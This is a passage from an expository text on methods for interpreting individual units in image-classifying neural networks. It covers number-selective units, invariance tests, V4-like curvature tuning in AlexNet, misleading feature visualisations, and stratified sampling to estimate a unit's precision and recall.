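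### Choosing units on one sample and testing them on another

A search through thousands of units will find some that look selective by chance, and they will still look selective if we plot their responses to the same images we used to find them. Suppose a unit's responses are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. Nasr and colleagues had 21 images for each number across the three sets, so the unit's average response to each number has a standard error of 0.22. The highest of the sixteen averages will typically be about 0.39 above the true mean. If we call the number with the highest average the unit's preference, pool all the units with the same preference and rescale the result from 0 to 1, we get a curve with a sharp peak.

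The peak would vanish on new images. Researchers should use one sample to choose which units to study and determine what each one responds to most, and a second sample to produce the curves and statistics they report.

Noise would not produce the gradual slopes in the number curves, because a unit that prefers eight only by chance is no more likely to respond to six than to thirty. Something that changes smoothly with number was driving the units, but it could have been either edge length or number itself.

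Nasr and colleagues tested the selected units as a group on new images. They trained a small network to judge from the units' activity whether two images had the same number of dots, and it was right for 81% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On trials the network got wrong, the units' average response to their preferred number was 91% of what it was on correct trials.

This is the strongest evidence in the study, because it shows that the selected units together carried usable information about number. It doesn't show that each unit was invariant, since a trained readout can combine units whose responses depend on dot size in different ways, so that the size effects cancel. Showing that the selected units were special would require a second readout from an equal number of units that failed the ANOVA.

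### Comparing with an untrained network

Zhang and Wu gave the original 336 images to a network with random weights and found that 12.8% of its units passed, more than in the trained network. They treated this result as absurd and as evidence of a flaw in the method. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Number Sense in Untrained Deep Neural Networks*, also found number-selective units in an untrained network, but concluded that number sense can arise from a network's structure before any learning.

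They traced the tuning to a combination of inputs that rise with number and inputs that fall. For example, suppose that for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dots, one input to a unit is 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, and another is 1, 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.33. The unit adds them, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, which gives 0, 0.5, 1, 0.67 and 0.33. It peaks at four dots, although neither input does. Random weights will produce some combinations like this by chance.

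Nasr and colleagues had reported that number-tuned units survived almost unchanged when they silenced all the units whose responses rose or fell steadily with number. The two findings may be compatible, because they silenced only units that passed the number-selectivity test and fit a straight line reasonably well. This could have left active some inputs that rise with number but also depend on dot size, which might fail the selectivity test, and some that level off, which might fit a line poorly.

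An untrained network is a baseline for claims about where a property comes from. Nasr and colleagues suggested that number selectivity could be a by-product of exposure to natural images, and the random networks show that units can pass this test without such exposure. They don't show that the trained network's units lack selectivity, because a unit's selectivity depends on how it responds to the dots, however its weights were set.

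How the baseline is made also matters. In an earlier version of the same group's work, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the trained weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet. Shuffling keeps the weight values but destroys their arrangement, so any difference from the trained network must come from the arrangement, whereas freshly drawn random weights could also differ in size or spread.

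Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined an untrained baseline with a crossed design in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*. The usual test barely separated the trained AlexNet from the untrained one. Number-selective units made up 7.7% of the last convolutional layer in the untrained network and 5.7% in the trained one, although tuning was sharper after training. A linear readout picked the larger of two numbers with 84.5% accuracy from the untrained units and 85.4% from the trained ones.

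They then used images with both white and black dots, and varied the total number and the proportion of white dots separately. In some pairs, the image with the higher proportion of white dots had fewer of them, such as 4 out of 6 compared with 10 out of 20. On these pairs, a readout from the untrained network identified the higher proportion correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, while one from the trained network was correct 60.6% of the time. That score is modest, but training had clearly changed something that counting selective units did not reveal. Across twelve architectures, the patterns of activity for number and for proportion also became more distinct after training.

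*Visual number sense for real-world scenes* extends the contrast beyond dots, reporting that trained and untrained versions of AlexNet differ in how groups of units code the number of objects in realistic scenes.

A network can also learn to name numbers very accurately without having many units that meet the original standard. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, trained a network that already recognised objects to name the number of dots in an image, from one to nine, which it eventually did with 99.6% accuracy. Of the top-layer units that had passed the two-way test before this training, only 2.9% kept their preferred number and 80% stopped passing. After training, 86% of all units in that layer responded to both the number of dots and the stimulus condition, so a search for strictly invariant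 units would have missed most of the layer.

In a parallel from the brain, Pohl and colleagues describe imaging work in which overlapping areas of the parietal cortex responded to both a numeral's value and its printed size. They suggest that neurons with mixed responses could jointly support an invariant readout of number when a task requires it.

### Two kinds of invariance

The rule for number units required a unit's response to stay the same, but many claims of invariance require only that its preference stay the same. A plot of the average response is a poor test of either.

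Suppose a unit's responses to a large square, cross and ring are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and its responses to the small versions are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The ranking of the shapes reverses, but the average response is 0.47 at both sizes, so a plot of average response against size would be flat. An experimenter claiming invariance should therefore report the response to each shape separately, or at least the ranking as well as the average.

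A unit can fail Nasr and colleagues' rule and still prefer the same number in every stimulus set. Given enough images, for example, the rule would exclude a unit that always preferred four items but responded half as strongly to triangles as to circles. Some of the units that dropped out in Zhang and Wu's larger samples may have been like this. Comparing each unit's preferred number between stimulus sets, on images that weren't used to select the unit, would show whether they were.

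### Why a flat curve is easy to get

An experiment can detect the change in response that a selectivity claim predicts, but an invariance claim predicts no change, which can happen for many uninteresting reasons.

A linear unit with *P* inputs and weights *w* responds to an image *x* with the dot product *w*·*x*. Adding a change *e* to the image makes the response *w*·*x* + *w*·*e*, so any *e* with *w*·*e* = 0 has no effect. This is one equation in *P* unknowns, and its solutions fill a space of *P* − 1 dimensions. With two pixels and weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the images (1, 1) and (0.4, 1.8) both give 1.4. With a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the response is constant along 150,527 independent directions and changes along only one.

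Even a direction chosen at random will look nearly flat. A step in a random direction changes the response by roughly 1/√*P* as much as an equally long step along *w*, which is about 6% for a patch of 256 pixels and 0.26% for the colour image. A ReLU leaves the flat directions flat, because its input doesn't change along them.

The ReLU can also flatten responses, because a unit that outputs zero throughout an experiment will seem invariant to everything in it. A sigmoid, which keeps a unit's output between 0 and 1, flattens responses when the pre-activation is high. A rise in pre-activation from 6 to 10 increases the output only from 0.998 to 0.99995.

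Three precautions help. The first is to start from a stimulus that gives an intermediate response, so that the unit's activation can rise or fall, and to record pre-activations as well. The second is to include a change that should alter the response, such as rotating the bar in a test of invariance to position, and to check that it does. The third is to choose a change to which a rival kind of unit would respond, because a flat curve is no evidence for the label if every plausible unit would have produced one.

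### Units with the same weights and different selectivity

All the images that give a unit the same response form its *iso-response surface*. For the linear unit, this surface is flat and perpendicular to *w*. It is also flat for units in any single layer where each unit applies a nonlinearity to its own pre-activation. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) compared such units with units that inhibit one another.

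Their sparse coding network represents each image patch with a small number of active units. Each unit first computes its feedforward drive, *b*, the dot product of its weights with the patch. It then receives inhibition from every other active unit, in proportion to the overlap between their weights. When the network settles, unit *k* has the activation

*a*ₖ = max(0, *b*ₖ − Σ *G*ₖₙ*a*ₙ − *λ*),

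where *G*ₖₙ is the dot product of the weights of units *k* and *n*, the sum runs over all the other units, and *λ* is a threshold.

Two units are enough to see the effect. Suppose each unit has weights of length 1 and a threshold of 0.1, and the two units' weights overlap by 0.6. We start with the patch that matches unit 1's weights, then add an amount *t* of a pattern that is at right angles to those weights and moves the patch towards unit 2's. Unit 1's feedforward drive stays at 1, while unit 2's is 0.6 + 0.8*t*.

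| *t* | Unit 1 without inhibition | Unit 1 with inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 0 |

Without inhibition, unit 1 is invariant to the added pattern. Adding inhibition while keeping the same weights allows the pattern to silence the unit. The iso-response surface then bends away from the origin, because the patch must contain more of unit 1's own pattern to offset the competition.

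Paiton and colleagues found this curvature in nearly all the relevant directions they examined. For each level of *overcompleteness* (the ratio of units to pixels), they sampled 100 units, each in 600 planes through image space. With 900 images per plane, that made 54 million images per level.

To measure the practical effect on natural images, they then gave a linear network and a sparse coding network identical feedforward weights, showed both 100,000 natural patches, and counted the patches that drove each unit to at least half its maximum response. The sparse coding units had fewer such patches on average, and those patches were closer in angle to the units' weights. Increasing overcompleteness reduced the count slightly further in the sparse coding network and made little difference in the linear one.

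Gratings, the striped patterns common in vision research, are a poor test of this difference. Sparse coding units had sharper orientation curves than the units in two comparison networks, but a linear unit can also have a sharp curve if its filter is long and thin. The sharpness of the curve therefore doesn't show whether the surface is flat or bent.

A linear unit's response to a patch is proportional to the patch's contrast times the cosine of the angle between the patch and the unit's weights. A patch at 60 degrees to the weights (an angle in image space, not the tilt of the stripes) therefore needs only twice the contrast to match the response to the preferred pattern. Paiton and colleagues point out that a high-contrast pattern with no orientation can drive a linear filter as strongly as an oriented pattern of medium contrast. An orientation curve measured at one contrast includes none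 of these cases. Testing each orientation at several contrasts would help, and adding patterns without an orientation would help more.

This comparison isolates one mechanism in a single layer. Paiton and colleagues note that several layers of ordinary units can also produce curved surfaces, so a unit deep in AlexNet may not behave like the linear one.

### Searching for images that leave the response unchanged

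An experimenter can search for the changes a unit ignores instead of guessing them. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) studies *level sets*, each of which contains every image that produces a given response. A unit is invariant to any change that keeps an image within one level set, even if we have no name for that change.

Wang and Ponce used an image generator controlled by 4,096 numbers, which let them move smoothly from one naturalistic image to another. At one site in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, the search for a strong stimulus led to a reddish-pink round object. The images that gave 80% of the maximum response formed a loop around it, and moving along the loop took the object through a circle of hues. The same site responded well to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast, so it seems to have been fairly tolerant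 of colour. Along many other level sets, the images changed in ways that Wang and Ponce found hard to put into words.

They also examined 60 units in each of six layers of a ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier, trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. For each unit, they first found an image that drove it strongly, then searched for images that produced a chosen response in the unit while looking as different as possible from the first image. Some searches began at the first image and others at random points.

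In every layer Wang and Ponce sampled, the searches from random points ended further away on average. They took this to mean that the units had several separate peaks, with no path of equally strong images between them. The peaks were most isolated in the higher layers. This conclusion assumes that a search from the first peak can reach everything connected to it, and it covers only images that the generator can make. Separate peaks also don't prove that a unit is polysemantic, since two of them could be different views of one object. But they give the experimenter specific images to compare, which a tuning curve around the first peak would not have supplied.

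The same idea extends from one unit to a whole layer. A *model metamer* of a photograph is an image that lies in the same level set as the photograph for every unit in the layer. The name comes from colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same. Because both images produce the same activations in the layer, everything the network computes from those activations is also the same.

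Images have many metamers whenever a layer has fewer units than the image has values. Keeping the activations of 4,096 units fixed imposes at most 4,096 constraints on small changes to a colour image with 150,528 values. To a first approximation, the image can therefore change in at least 146,432 independent directions without affecting any of the units.

Testing whether people share those invariances requires human viewers. An experimenter can start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the layer responds as it does to a photograph of a dog. The network will then classify the result as it classifies the photograph. If people see only a meaningless texture, the layer is invariant to differences that matter to them, and its success on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this. Such an image is off-manifold, though, so it can refute the claim that the layer shares human invariances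 across all possible images, but not the claim that it shares them across photographs.

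## Checking whether synthetic responses carry over to natural inputs

An off-manifold image can refute a claim about all possible inputs, but most claims about units concern the inputs a network normally processes. Someone who calls a unit a curve detector usually means it detects curves in photographs, so the evidence has to include photographs.

Researchers can compare the size of a unit's responses to synthetic and natural images, which would reveal a unit that responds to white arcs but hardly at all to natural curves. They can also use the synthetic results to predict how the unit will respond to photographs, then test those predictions. Finally, they can look at the images that drive the unit most and least in each set, which often suggest a better label.

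For the unit that responds to curves, text and fur, the description "responds to curves near this orientation" predicts responses perfectly on a blank background. In the 10,000 natural patches, it predicts 0.8 for the 100 patches with the preferred curve and zero for the other 9,900. But the unit's response is 0.7 for 200 of those 9,900 and 0.6 for another 500. The correlation between prediction and response therefore falls from 1 to 0.42, and the description accounts for only 18% of the variance. For the pure unit, the correlation would stay at 1.

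### A curvature test with 362 shapes

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, made most of these comparisons on AlexNet. Many neurons in V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual system that sends signals to IT, respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point on the left. Pospisil and colleagues asked whether a network trained only to classify photographs has units like this.

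The stimuli came from the original V4 experiments, which used 51 closed shapes at up to eight rotations each, for a total of 362 images. Each image showed a white silhouette, at most 32 pixels across, on a black field 227 pixels wide. AlexNet has over 1.5 million units, but most repeat the same computation at different positions. Keeping one central unit for each filter at every step of the convolutional layers, plus every unit in the three later layers, left 22,096 units.

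To describe a unit's responses, they fitted the *angular position and curvature model*, which physiologists had developed for V4. The model treats a shape as a list of points along its outline. Each point has a curvature *c*, from −1 for a sharp notch to +1 for a sharp tip, and an angular position *a* around the centre of the shape. The predicted response is

*R* = *k* × max over all points of [exp(−(*c* − *μ*)²/2*σ*²) × exp(−(*a* − *φ*)²/2*τ*²)].

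The two exponentials are Gaussian tuning curves, one for curvature (preferred value *μ*, width *σ*) and one for position (preferred value *φ*, width *τ*). *k* scales the result. Because the formula takes the maximum, only the best-matching point on the outline affects the result.

One V4 neuron, for example, had a best fit of *μ* = 1.0, *σ* = 0.39, *φ* = 180° and *τ* = 23°, meaning that it preferred a sharp tip on the left. If a shape's best-matching point is a blunter tip, with a curvature of 0.6 at 203°, the model predicts 0.59 × 0.61 = 0.36 of the maximum response. For each unit in AlexNet, Pospisil and colleagues tried 65,536 combinations of the four tuning parameters and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses.

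The AlexNet study excluded units whose responses were much more or much less sparse than those of V4 neurons. About 13% of units output zero for every shape, and another 7% responded to only one shape at one rotation. The results therefore apply only to the AlexNet units that silhouettes can activate.

Many of the remaining units fitted well. Unit 113 of the second convolutional layer, Conv2-113, reached a correlation of 0.78, with a preference for a sharp tip at the upper left. The eight shapes that drove it most all had such a tip, and none of the eight that drove it least did. The 109 V4 neurons had a higher median correlation than any layer once Pospisil and colleagues corrected for noise in the neurons' responses, which AlexNet's responses don't have. Without that correction, every layer from the second onwards had a somewhat higher median than V4.

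Training made a clear difference here, unlike in the counts of number-selective units. In a version of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, and none matched the best units in the trained network. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, the model fit them poorly, so its flexibility alone doesn't explain the original fits.

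### One unit at two positions

If Conv2-113 detects a tip at the upper left of an object, it should respond most strongly to the same shapes when the object moves, even if those responses rise or fall. To test this, Pospisil and colleagues moved the whole shape set sideways in two-pixel steps and correlated the responses at each position with those at the centre.

With the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but the correlation was close to zero, so the unit was responding to a different selection of shapes.

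Pospisil and colleagues searched 50,000 ImageNet images and found that lines at one orientation drove Conv2-113 best, while texture running roughly at right angles to them suppressed it most. A shape that tapers to a tip at the upper left drives the unit through the long edges leading up to the tip. When the shapes move, a different part of each outline falls where the unit is most sensitive, so different shapes drive it. The curvature model fitted the centred shapes well because, in that set and at that position, the lines that drive the unit usually came with a tip at the upper left.

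Some of the drop in correlation may occur because the widest shapes move partly out of view. Units in this layer receive input from a region 51 pixels wide, so a shift of 13 pixels pushes the edges of these shapes just outside it. But on average across the layer, the correlation fell quickly even for small shifts that kept every shape entirely in view.

To compare units, Pospisil and colleagues gave each one a single score that combined its responses at all positions. They computed the covariance between the responses at each pair of positions, added up these covariances, and divided the total by the sum of the products of the corresponding standard deviations. The score is 1 if the responses at different positions are perfectly correlated and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Positions where the responses vary more get more weight.

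Suppose a unit's responses have a standard deviation of 1 at two positions and 0.1 at a third. The correlation is 0.9 between the first two positions and zero between either of them and the third. The average correlation is 0.3, but the score is 0.9/(1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.75 because it weights each correlation by the product of the two standard deviations. This weighting keeps faint responses from dominating the score, but a unit can then score fairly high even if its preferences change entirely at one position. Conv2-113 scored 0.70, partly because the score covers only positions where every shape fits inside the unit's receptive field, the region that can affect its response.

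Only the last four layers had median scores close to or above that of 39 V4 neurons from a second experiment. In the untrained network, units in the last three layers rarely reached the trained network's medians. Convolution alone doesn't guarantee that a unit's response is invariant to position. Shifting the image shifts a filter's whole map of activations, but a single unit stays at one place on that map, so its activation can change a great deal as the pattern moves.

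### What photographs add to the description

Pospisil and colleagues also compared the range of responses to the 362 shapes and to 362 random photographs. In the convolutional layers, shapes typically produced a range as wide as photographs did, or wider. The first layer responded especially strongly to the shapes, because a white edge on black has very high contrast. In the three later layers (FC6, FC7 and FC8), where each unit takes input from the whole previous layer, the range for shapes was a third to a half of that for photographs. Making the shapes larger or dimmer didn't change this pattern.

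They then took the ten units in each layer that came closest to ideal curvature tuning with full invariance to position. For each unit, they divided its highest response to any of the 50,000 photographs by its highest response to any shape. The average ratio was about 2 in Conv2 to Conv4, 4 to 5 in FC6 and FC7, and more than 8 in FC8. Only two of these units responded more strongly to a shape than to any photograph. Both were in Conv4 and responded to bright circular regions, and their best stimulus was the large white circle.

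Sample size could explain much of the ratio of 2 for Conv2, because the highest value in a large sample tends to be higher than in a small one. If the responses to shapes and photographs came from the same normal distribution with a mean of zero, the highest of 50,000 would be about 1.4 times the highest of 362. Pospisil and colleagues also searched all 729 positions of the Conv2 filter in every photograph for the best patches, which would raise the expected ratio to about 1.9 if the patches were independent. Real responses aren't normally distributed and neighbouring patches are alike, but the Conv2 result is compatible with shapes and photographs driving those units about equally well. The FC units have only one position each, so sample size is unlikely to account for much of their ratio of 8.

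FC8 is a useful layer for testing the method because training ties each of its units to a known category. The unit for red wolves had a correlation of 0.73 with the curvature model and an invariance score of 0.91, so it would have counted as a good V4-like unit. Its best fit was a shallow notch near the top of the outline, like the one between two pointed ears in a silhouette. Of the ten best output units, five were for animals with ears or horns (red wolf, red fox, kit fox, grey fox and impala) and five were for rounded things (golf balls, ping-pong balls, rugby balls, bathing caps and car mirrors).

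The curvature description of the red wolf unit is correct but incomplete. A notch between two points does raise the unit's activation, yet an experimenter who had only the silhouettes would have called it a notch detector and missed its actual role.

The description held up better in the middle layers, where the photographs that produced the strongest responses often contained the predicted piece of an object's border. One Conv3 unit responded best to the lower edges of light objects, particularly dogs' paws. A Conv5 unit responded to the upward-pointing tops of objects, such as wolves' ears and church steeples. In Conv2, patterned bedspreads and cushions produced responses as strong as those to the edges of objects.

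Pospisil and colleagues concluded that several properties drive the late units, including shape, texture and colour. They still saw the result as support for artificial stimuli, which had identified a real part of each unit's selectivity while varying only a small part of what the unit responds to. They raised the same doubt about the brain, where a V4 neuron that seems to encode curvature may also respond to the textures or colours of objects that matter to the monkey. Settling this would take longer recordings with richer images.

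They compared the label with the photographs only by eye. The curvature model can't predict the response to a photograph, because its input is a list of points on a closed outline. One way around this would be to cut objects out of photographs and show each one four times: in its original scene, alone on black, as a white silhouette, and as a silhouette filled with a different texture. If only the outline matters, the unit should rank the objects in the same order in all four versions.

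### Strong responses by a different route

A unit's strong response to a synthetic image may arise differently from its strong response to a photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in feature visualisations, which an optimiser makes by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a unit's activation. Researchers often treat the resulting image as a picture of what the unit detects.

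Geirhos and colleagues first showed that a visualisation can have nothing to do with a unit's behaviour on photographs. They built a small circuit around a unit *D* that responds to doughnuts, a unit *F* that responds to feathers, and a classifier *E* that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a feature visualisation. In outline, the circuit computes

*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*), *C* = max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*)) and *A* = *B* + *C*,

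where *k* is a large constant. Suppose *D* = 3, *F* = 8 and *k* = 100. For a photograph, *B* is 0 and *C* is 8, so unit *A* copies the feather unit. For a visualisation, *B* is 3 and *C* is 0, so *A* copies the doughnut unit. The optimiser can raise *A* only by raising *D*, and it produces a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in InceptionV1's last layer a mismatched visualisation in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

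Geirhos and colleagues' second trick, which needed no classifier, relied on visualisations usually driving units far harder than photographs do. They modified a layer of ResNet-50 by adding units that stay at zero until their input exceeds the range photographs produce. All 512 visualisations in the layer then looked nearly the same, but the network's accuracy did not change.

Both networks were built to mislead, so the more important experiment used an ordinary InceptionV1. Geirhos and colleagues took output units, whose categories are known, and compared the activations that visualisations and photographs produced in every earlier layer. They rescaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same category scored 1 and two of different categories scored 0. For instance, if the raw correlations in a layer were 0.50 for the same category and 0.30 for different categories, a visualisation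 with a correlation of 0.32 to photographs of its own category would score (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

In the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations' similarity scores were close to zero, meaning that a visualisation for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza were. The scores rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

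These experiments tested optimised images, not simple shapes. White silhouettes aren't optimised to exploit a particular unit and usually don't push activations far beyond their natural range, so the second trick would be less likely to affect them. The first trick would still work if someone trained the classifier to recognise silhouettes. It therefore proves that responses to shapes and to photographs can be independent, but not that training on ImageNet often makes them independent.

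The comparison of earlier layers would be easy to repeat with shapes, but a white silhouette has no texture or colour, so it will differ from photographs in thousands of units that have little influence on the unit being studied. A better comparison uses each input channel's contribution to that unit, which is the channel's activation times its weight. Suppose a silhouette and a photograph both bring the unit's pre-activation to 1.0, but edge channels supply 0.9 of that for the silhouette and only 0.2 for the photograph, with fur channels supplying the rest. The unit then responds equally to both images, but through different channels, and a tuning curve for the silhouette would mainly describe how the edge channels drive the unit.

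However, off-manifold responses are not necessarily arbitrary. Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018), in *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed 64 abstract shapes to AlexNet and two VGG networks, none of which had been trained on such silhouettes. They measured how differently each layer responded to every pair of shapes, and compared these differences with those in recordings from 119 neurons in monkey IT. The rank correlation peaked at around 0.6 in the deep convolutional layers, significantly higher than in the same layers of untrained networks.

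Training on photographs evidently led the networks to represent abstract shapes in a way that resembles the brain's. But this result is about whole layers. A random tenth of the responsive units in AlexNet's best layer matched the brain about as well as all of them did, so the match is weak evidence of what any single unit detects.

### The argument over artificial stimuli

Neuroscientists have disagreed about the use of artificial and natural stimuli for decades. In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued against relying on simple stimuli and named biased stimuli as one reason to doubt that the standard picture of V1 was nearly complete.

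In *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, David, Vinje and Gallant (2004) recorded from awake macaques while showing them a stimulus with natural statistics and a changing sequence of gratings. They fitted a receptive field model to each set of responses separately. The structure of the receptive field depended on which set they used, which should not happen if a neuron has one fixed filter.

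Sharpee and Victor (2008), in *Contextual modulation of V1 receptive fields depends on their spatial symmetry*, write that receptive fields measured with simple stimuli typically fail to predict responses to complex ones. They compared two sets of stimuli with the same average brightness, contrast and correlations between pairs of pixels, so the sets differed only in more complicated statistics. A recent paper, *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception*, still calls the usual small set of simple stimuli inadequate because it covers a very small range of the features in natural scenes.

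Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon argued in *In Praise of Artifice* (2005) that artificial stimuli are better than natural ones for working out what a neuron computes, though they agreed that a theory of vision must eventually predict responses to natural scenes. Artificial stimuli can separate features that occur together in photographs, such as a wolf's ears and its fur.

Simple stimuli also have a mathematical justification, which Victor (2026) sets out in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*. If a neuron is linear, its response to a sum of images is the sum of its responses to each, so measuring one response along each dimension determines its response to every image. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, 256 spots of light would be enough, and so would 256 suitable gratings. Victor then argues that researchers who favor simple stimuli and those who favor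 natural ones have more in common than they think.

Random noise stops working for neurons further from the eye, which are often strongly nonlinear or respond to very few patterns. It avoids favouring any particular axis, but it almost never contains a pattern that such a neuron responds to. If a unit responded only to one exact arrangement of 64 black and white pixels, random images would produce that arrangement about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tries. Victor describes natural images as a shortcut to the small regions of image space where these neurons respond.

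Victor thinks advocates of synthetic and natural stimuli both want to describe a system over a wide range of inputs, using stimuli that engage its normal mechanisms. The gap between them looks wide because nobody yet has a good mathematical description of natural images. We know, for example, how their power falls off with spatial frequency, but an image made to match only that property doesn't look natural at all.

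Computer-generated images that share some statistics with natural images are a middle ground between simple synthetic stimuli and natural inputs. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* used synthetic textures that reproduce many of the statistics of natural textures. Each texture had a control image made by randomising the Fourier phases, which keeps the same mix of orientations and spatial frequencies but destroys the more complex structure. On average, V1 neurons respond equally to the two kinds of image, while neurons in the next area, V2, respond more to the naturalistic textures. A tuning curve for orientation or spatial frequency could not have revealed this difference.

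The same control is easy to run on a network. If scrambling the phases of photographs hardly affects a unit's responses, orientation and frequency may describe the unit well, but if the responses collapse, those two properties are not enough to describe it. Researchers can easily test artificial networks with both kinds of image, using shapes to isolate a property and photographs to find out how much of the unit's normal behaviour that property explains.

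### Images that suppress a unit

Most searches, synthetic or natural, look for the stimuli that drive a unit most strongly. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) found in *A Tale of Two Tails* that this gives an incomplete description of V4 neurons. If a neuron responds to one kind of feature and ignores everything else, its responses to random photographs should cluster near zero, with a long tail of high values. Gondur and colleagues measured this by skewness, which is about 2 for a distribution with one long tail and close to 0 for one with two similar tails. The median skewness was 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet-50, after the ReLU, but only 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons.

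Low skewness alone doesn't prove that particular images suppress a neuron, so the researchers tested for suppression. They trained a network to predict each neuron's responses, used it to rank 500,000 photographs, and showed the monkey the ten from each end of the ranking. For a typical neuron, the images chosen to excite it produced a response higher than 98.5% of those to random photographs. The images chosen to suppress it produced a response higher than only about 5.5%, and below the neuron's firing rate for a blank grey screen. These *anti-preferred* images had as much contrast and detail as the preferred ones, and knowing what a neuron preferred gave little help in guessing what suppressed it.

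The most suppressive feature in photographs may be missing from the synthetic set, as foliage was in the earlier example. In AlexNet, Pospisil and colleagues found a Conv5 unit that responded to the rounded tops of white dogs' heads and responded least to human faces below the eyebrows, which no one would have guessed from any set of silhouettes.

Researchers can find suppressive images in a network by reading pre-activations, but interpreting the images can be harder. In AlexNet's fully connected layers, the most suppressive photographs were too varied for Pospisil and colleagues to learn much from them. Gondur and colleagues asked people to judge which of two images would produce the larger response. For models of V4 neurons, people did best when they first saw both preferred and anti-preferred examples, but for ResNet-50 units, they did no better with both than with preferred examples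 alone.

Gondur and colleagues trained small networks to predict the responses of ResNet-50 units. The predictions were substantially better when the training set included both images that strongly activate a unit and images that don't, even for units with a ReLU. The researchers explain this with the example of a unit that responds to dogs. A network trained only on images of dogs may learn how the unit's response varies with breed and size, but not that cats and aeroplanes don't activate it.

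## Sampling a dataset for unrelated inputs that drive the unit

The photographs that most excite or most suppress a unit lie at the ends of its range, and nearly all of a network's inputs fall in between. To estimate how often something other than the named feature drives the unit, researchers need a random sample of ordinary inputs, with labels that don't depend on the unit's response.

Precision and recall can summarise the result. *Precision* is the share of inputs above a stated activation that contain the feature. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of inputs containing the feature that exceed that activation. Precision measures specificity, but it also depends on how common the feature is. For example, a smoke alarm that detects every fire and also goes off on 1% of other days has a precision of about 22% in a factory with one fire a year, and 0.3% in a house with one fire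 a century.

### Drawing and weighting the sample

Suppose someone calls a unit a curve detector and has run it on a million image patches, each covering the region that can affect the unit. Labelling every patch by hand is impractical, and a simple random sample of 1,000 would contain only about two of the 2,000 patches that activate the unit most. *Stratified sampling* avoids both problems by dividing the patches into bands by activation and drawing some at random from every band.

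The labeller sees the patches in shuffled order, without their activations, and answers a question fixed in advance, such as whether the patch contains a curve within 15 degrees of the preferred orientation. The activations are hidden because someone who knows that a patch strongly activated the unit may look for a curve until they find one. Labelling a few hundred images this way is manageable, and researchers have done it for supposed curve detectors in InceptionV1. The table gives invented results for 200 patches per band.

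| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Patches in the band | Labelled as curves, out of 200 | Estimated curves in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700,000 | 2 | 7,000 |
| Up to 25% | 200,000 | 6 | 6,000 |
| 25 to 50% | 80,000 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 50 to 75% | 18,000 | 80 | 7,200 |
| Above 75% | 2,000 | 190 | 1,900 |

The last column weights each band by its natural size and adds up to 30,100 curves. At a threshold of 75% of the maximum, precision is 95% and recall is 6%. Someone who looked only at this top band would call the unit an excellent curve detector, although it misses 94% of the curves. Lowering the threshold to 50% gives a precision of 46% (9,100/20,000) and a recall of 30%. At 25%, precision is 17% and recall is 57%.

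Skipping the weighting would overstate the precision at the 50% threshold. In the top two bands, 270 of the 400 labelled patches contain curves, or 68%. The weighted estimate is only 46% because the weaker band holds nine times as many patches as the stronger one.

Recall is harder to estimate than precision because it depends on how many curves the zero band contains, and the labeller found only two in a sample of 200 from that band. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion is about 0.1% to 3.6%, or 850 to 25,000 curves. Even if every other estimate were exact, recall at the 50% threshold could be between 19% and 38%.

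Labeling more patches from the zero band would improve the estimate. The most efficient way to estimate the total number of curves is to allocate labels to each band in proportion to *N*√(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *N* is the number of patches in the band and *q* is the share that contain a curve. In this example, about half of the thousand labels should go to the zero band. Splitting that band by pre-activation would also help, because patches that fall just short of activating the unit are more likely to contain curves than patches that strongly suppress it.

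The patches without curves are as useful as those with them. The 120 patches without curves in the 50 to 75% band represent about 10,800 in the dataset that drive the unit to at least half its maximum for some other reason. If 70 of the 120 contain printed text, text accounts for roughly 6,300 of the 10,800. The researcher can then test whether text without curved letters, such as the LIFE sign, drives the unit.

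### One butterfly unit, several scores

Every photograph used to train an image classifier already has a category label. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) used these labels to compare measures of selectivity in AlexNet. They ran all of the roughly 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and analysed 5,210 units from the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it.

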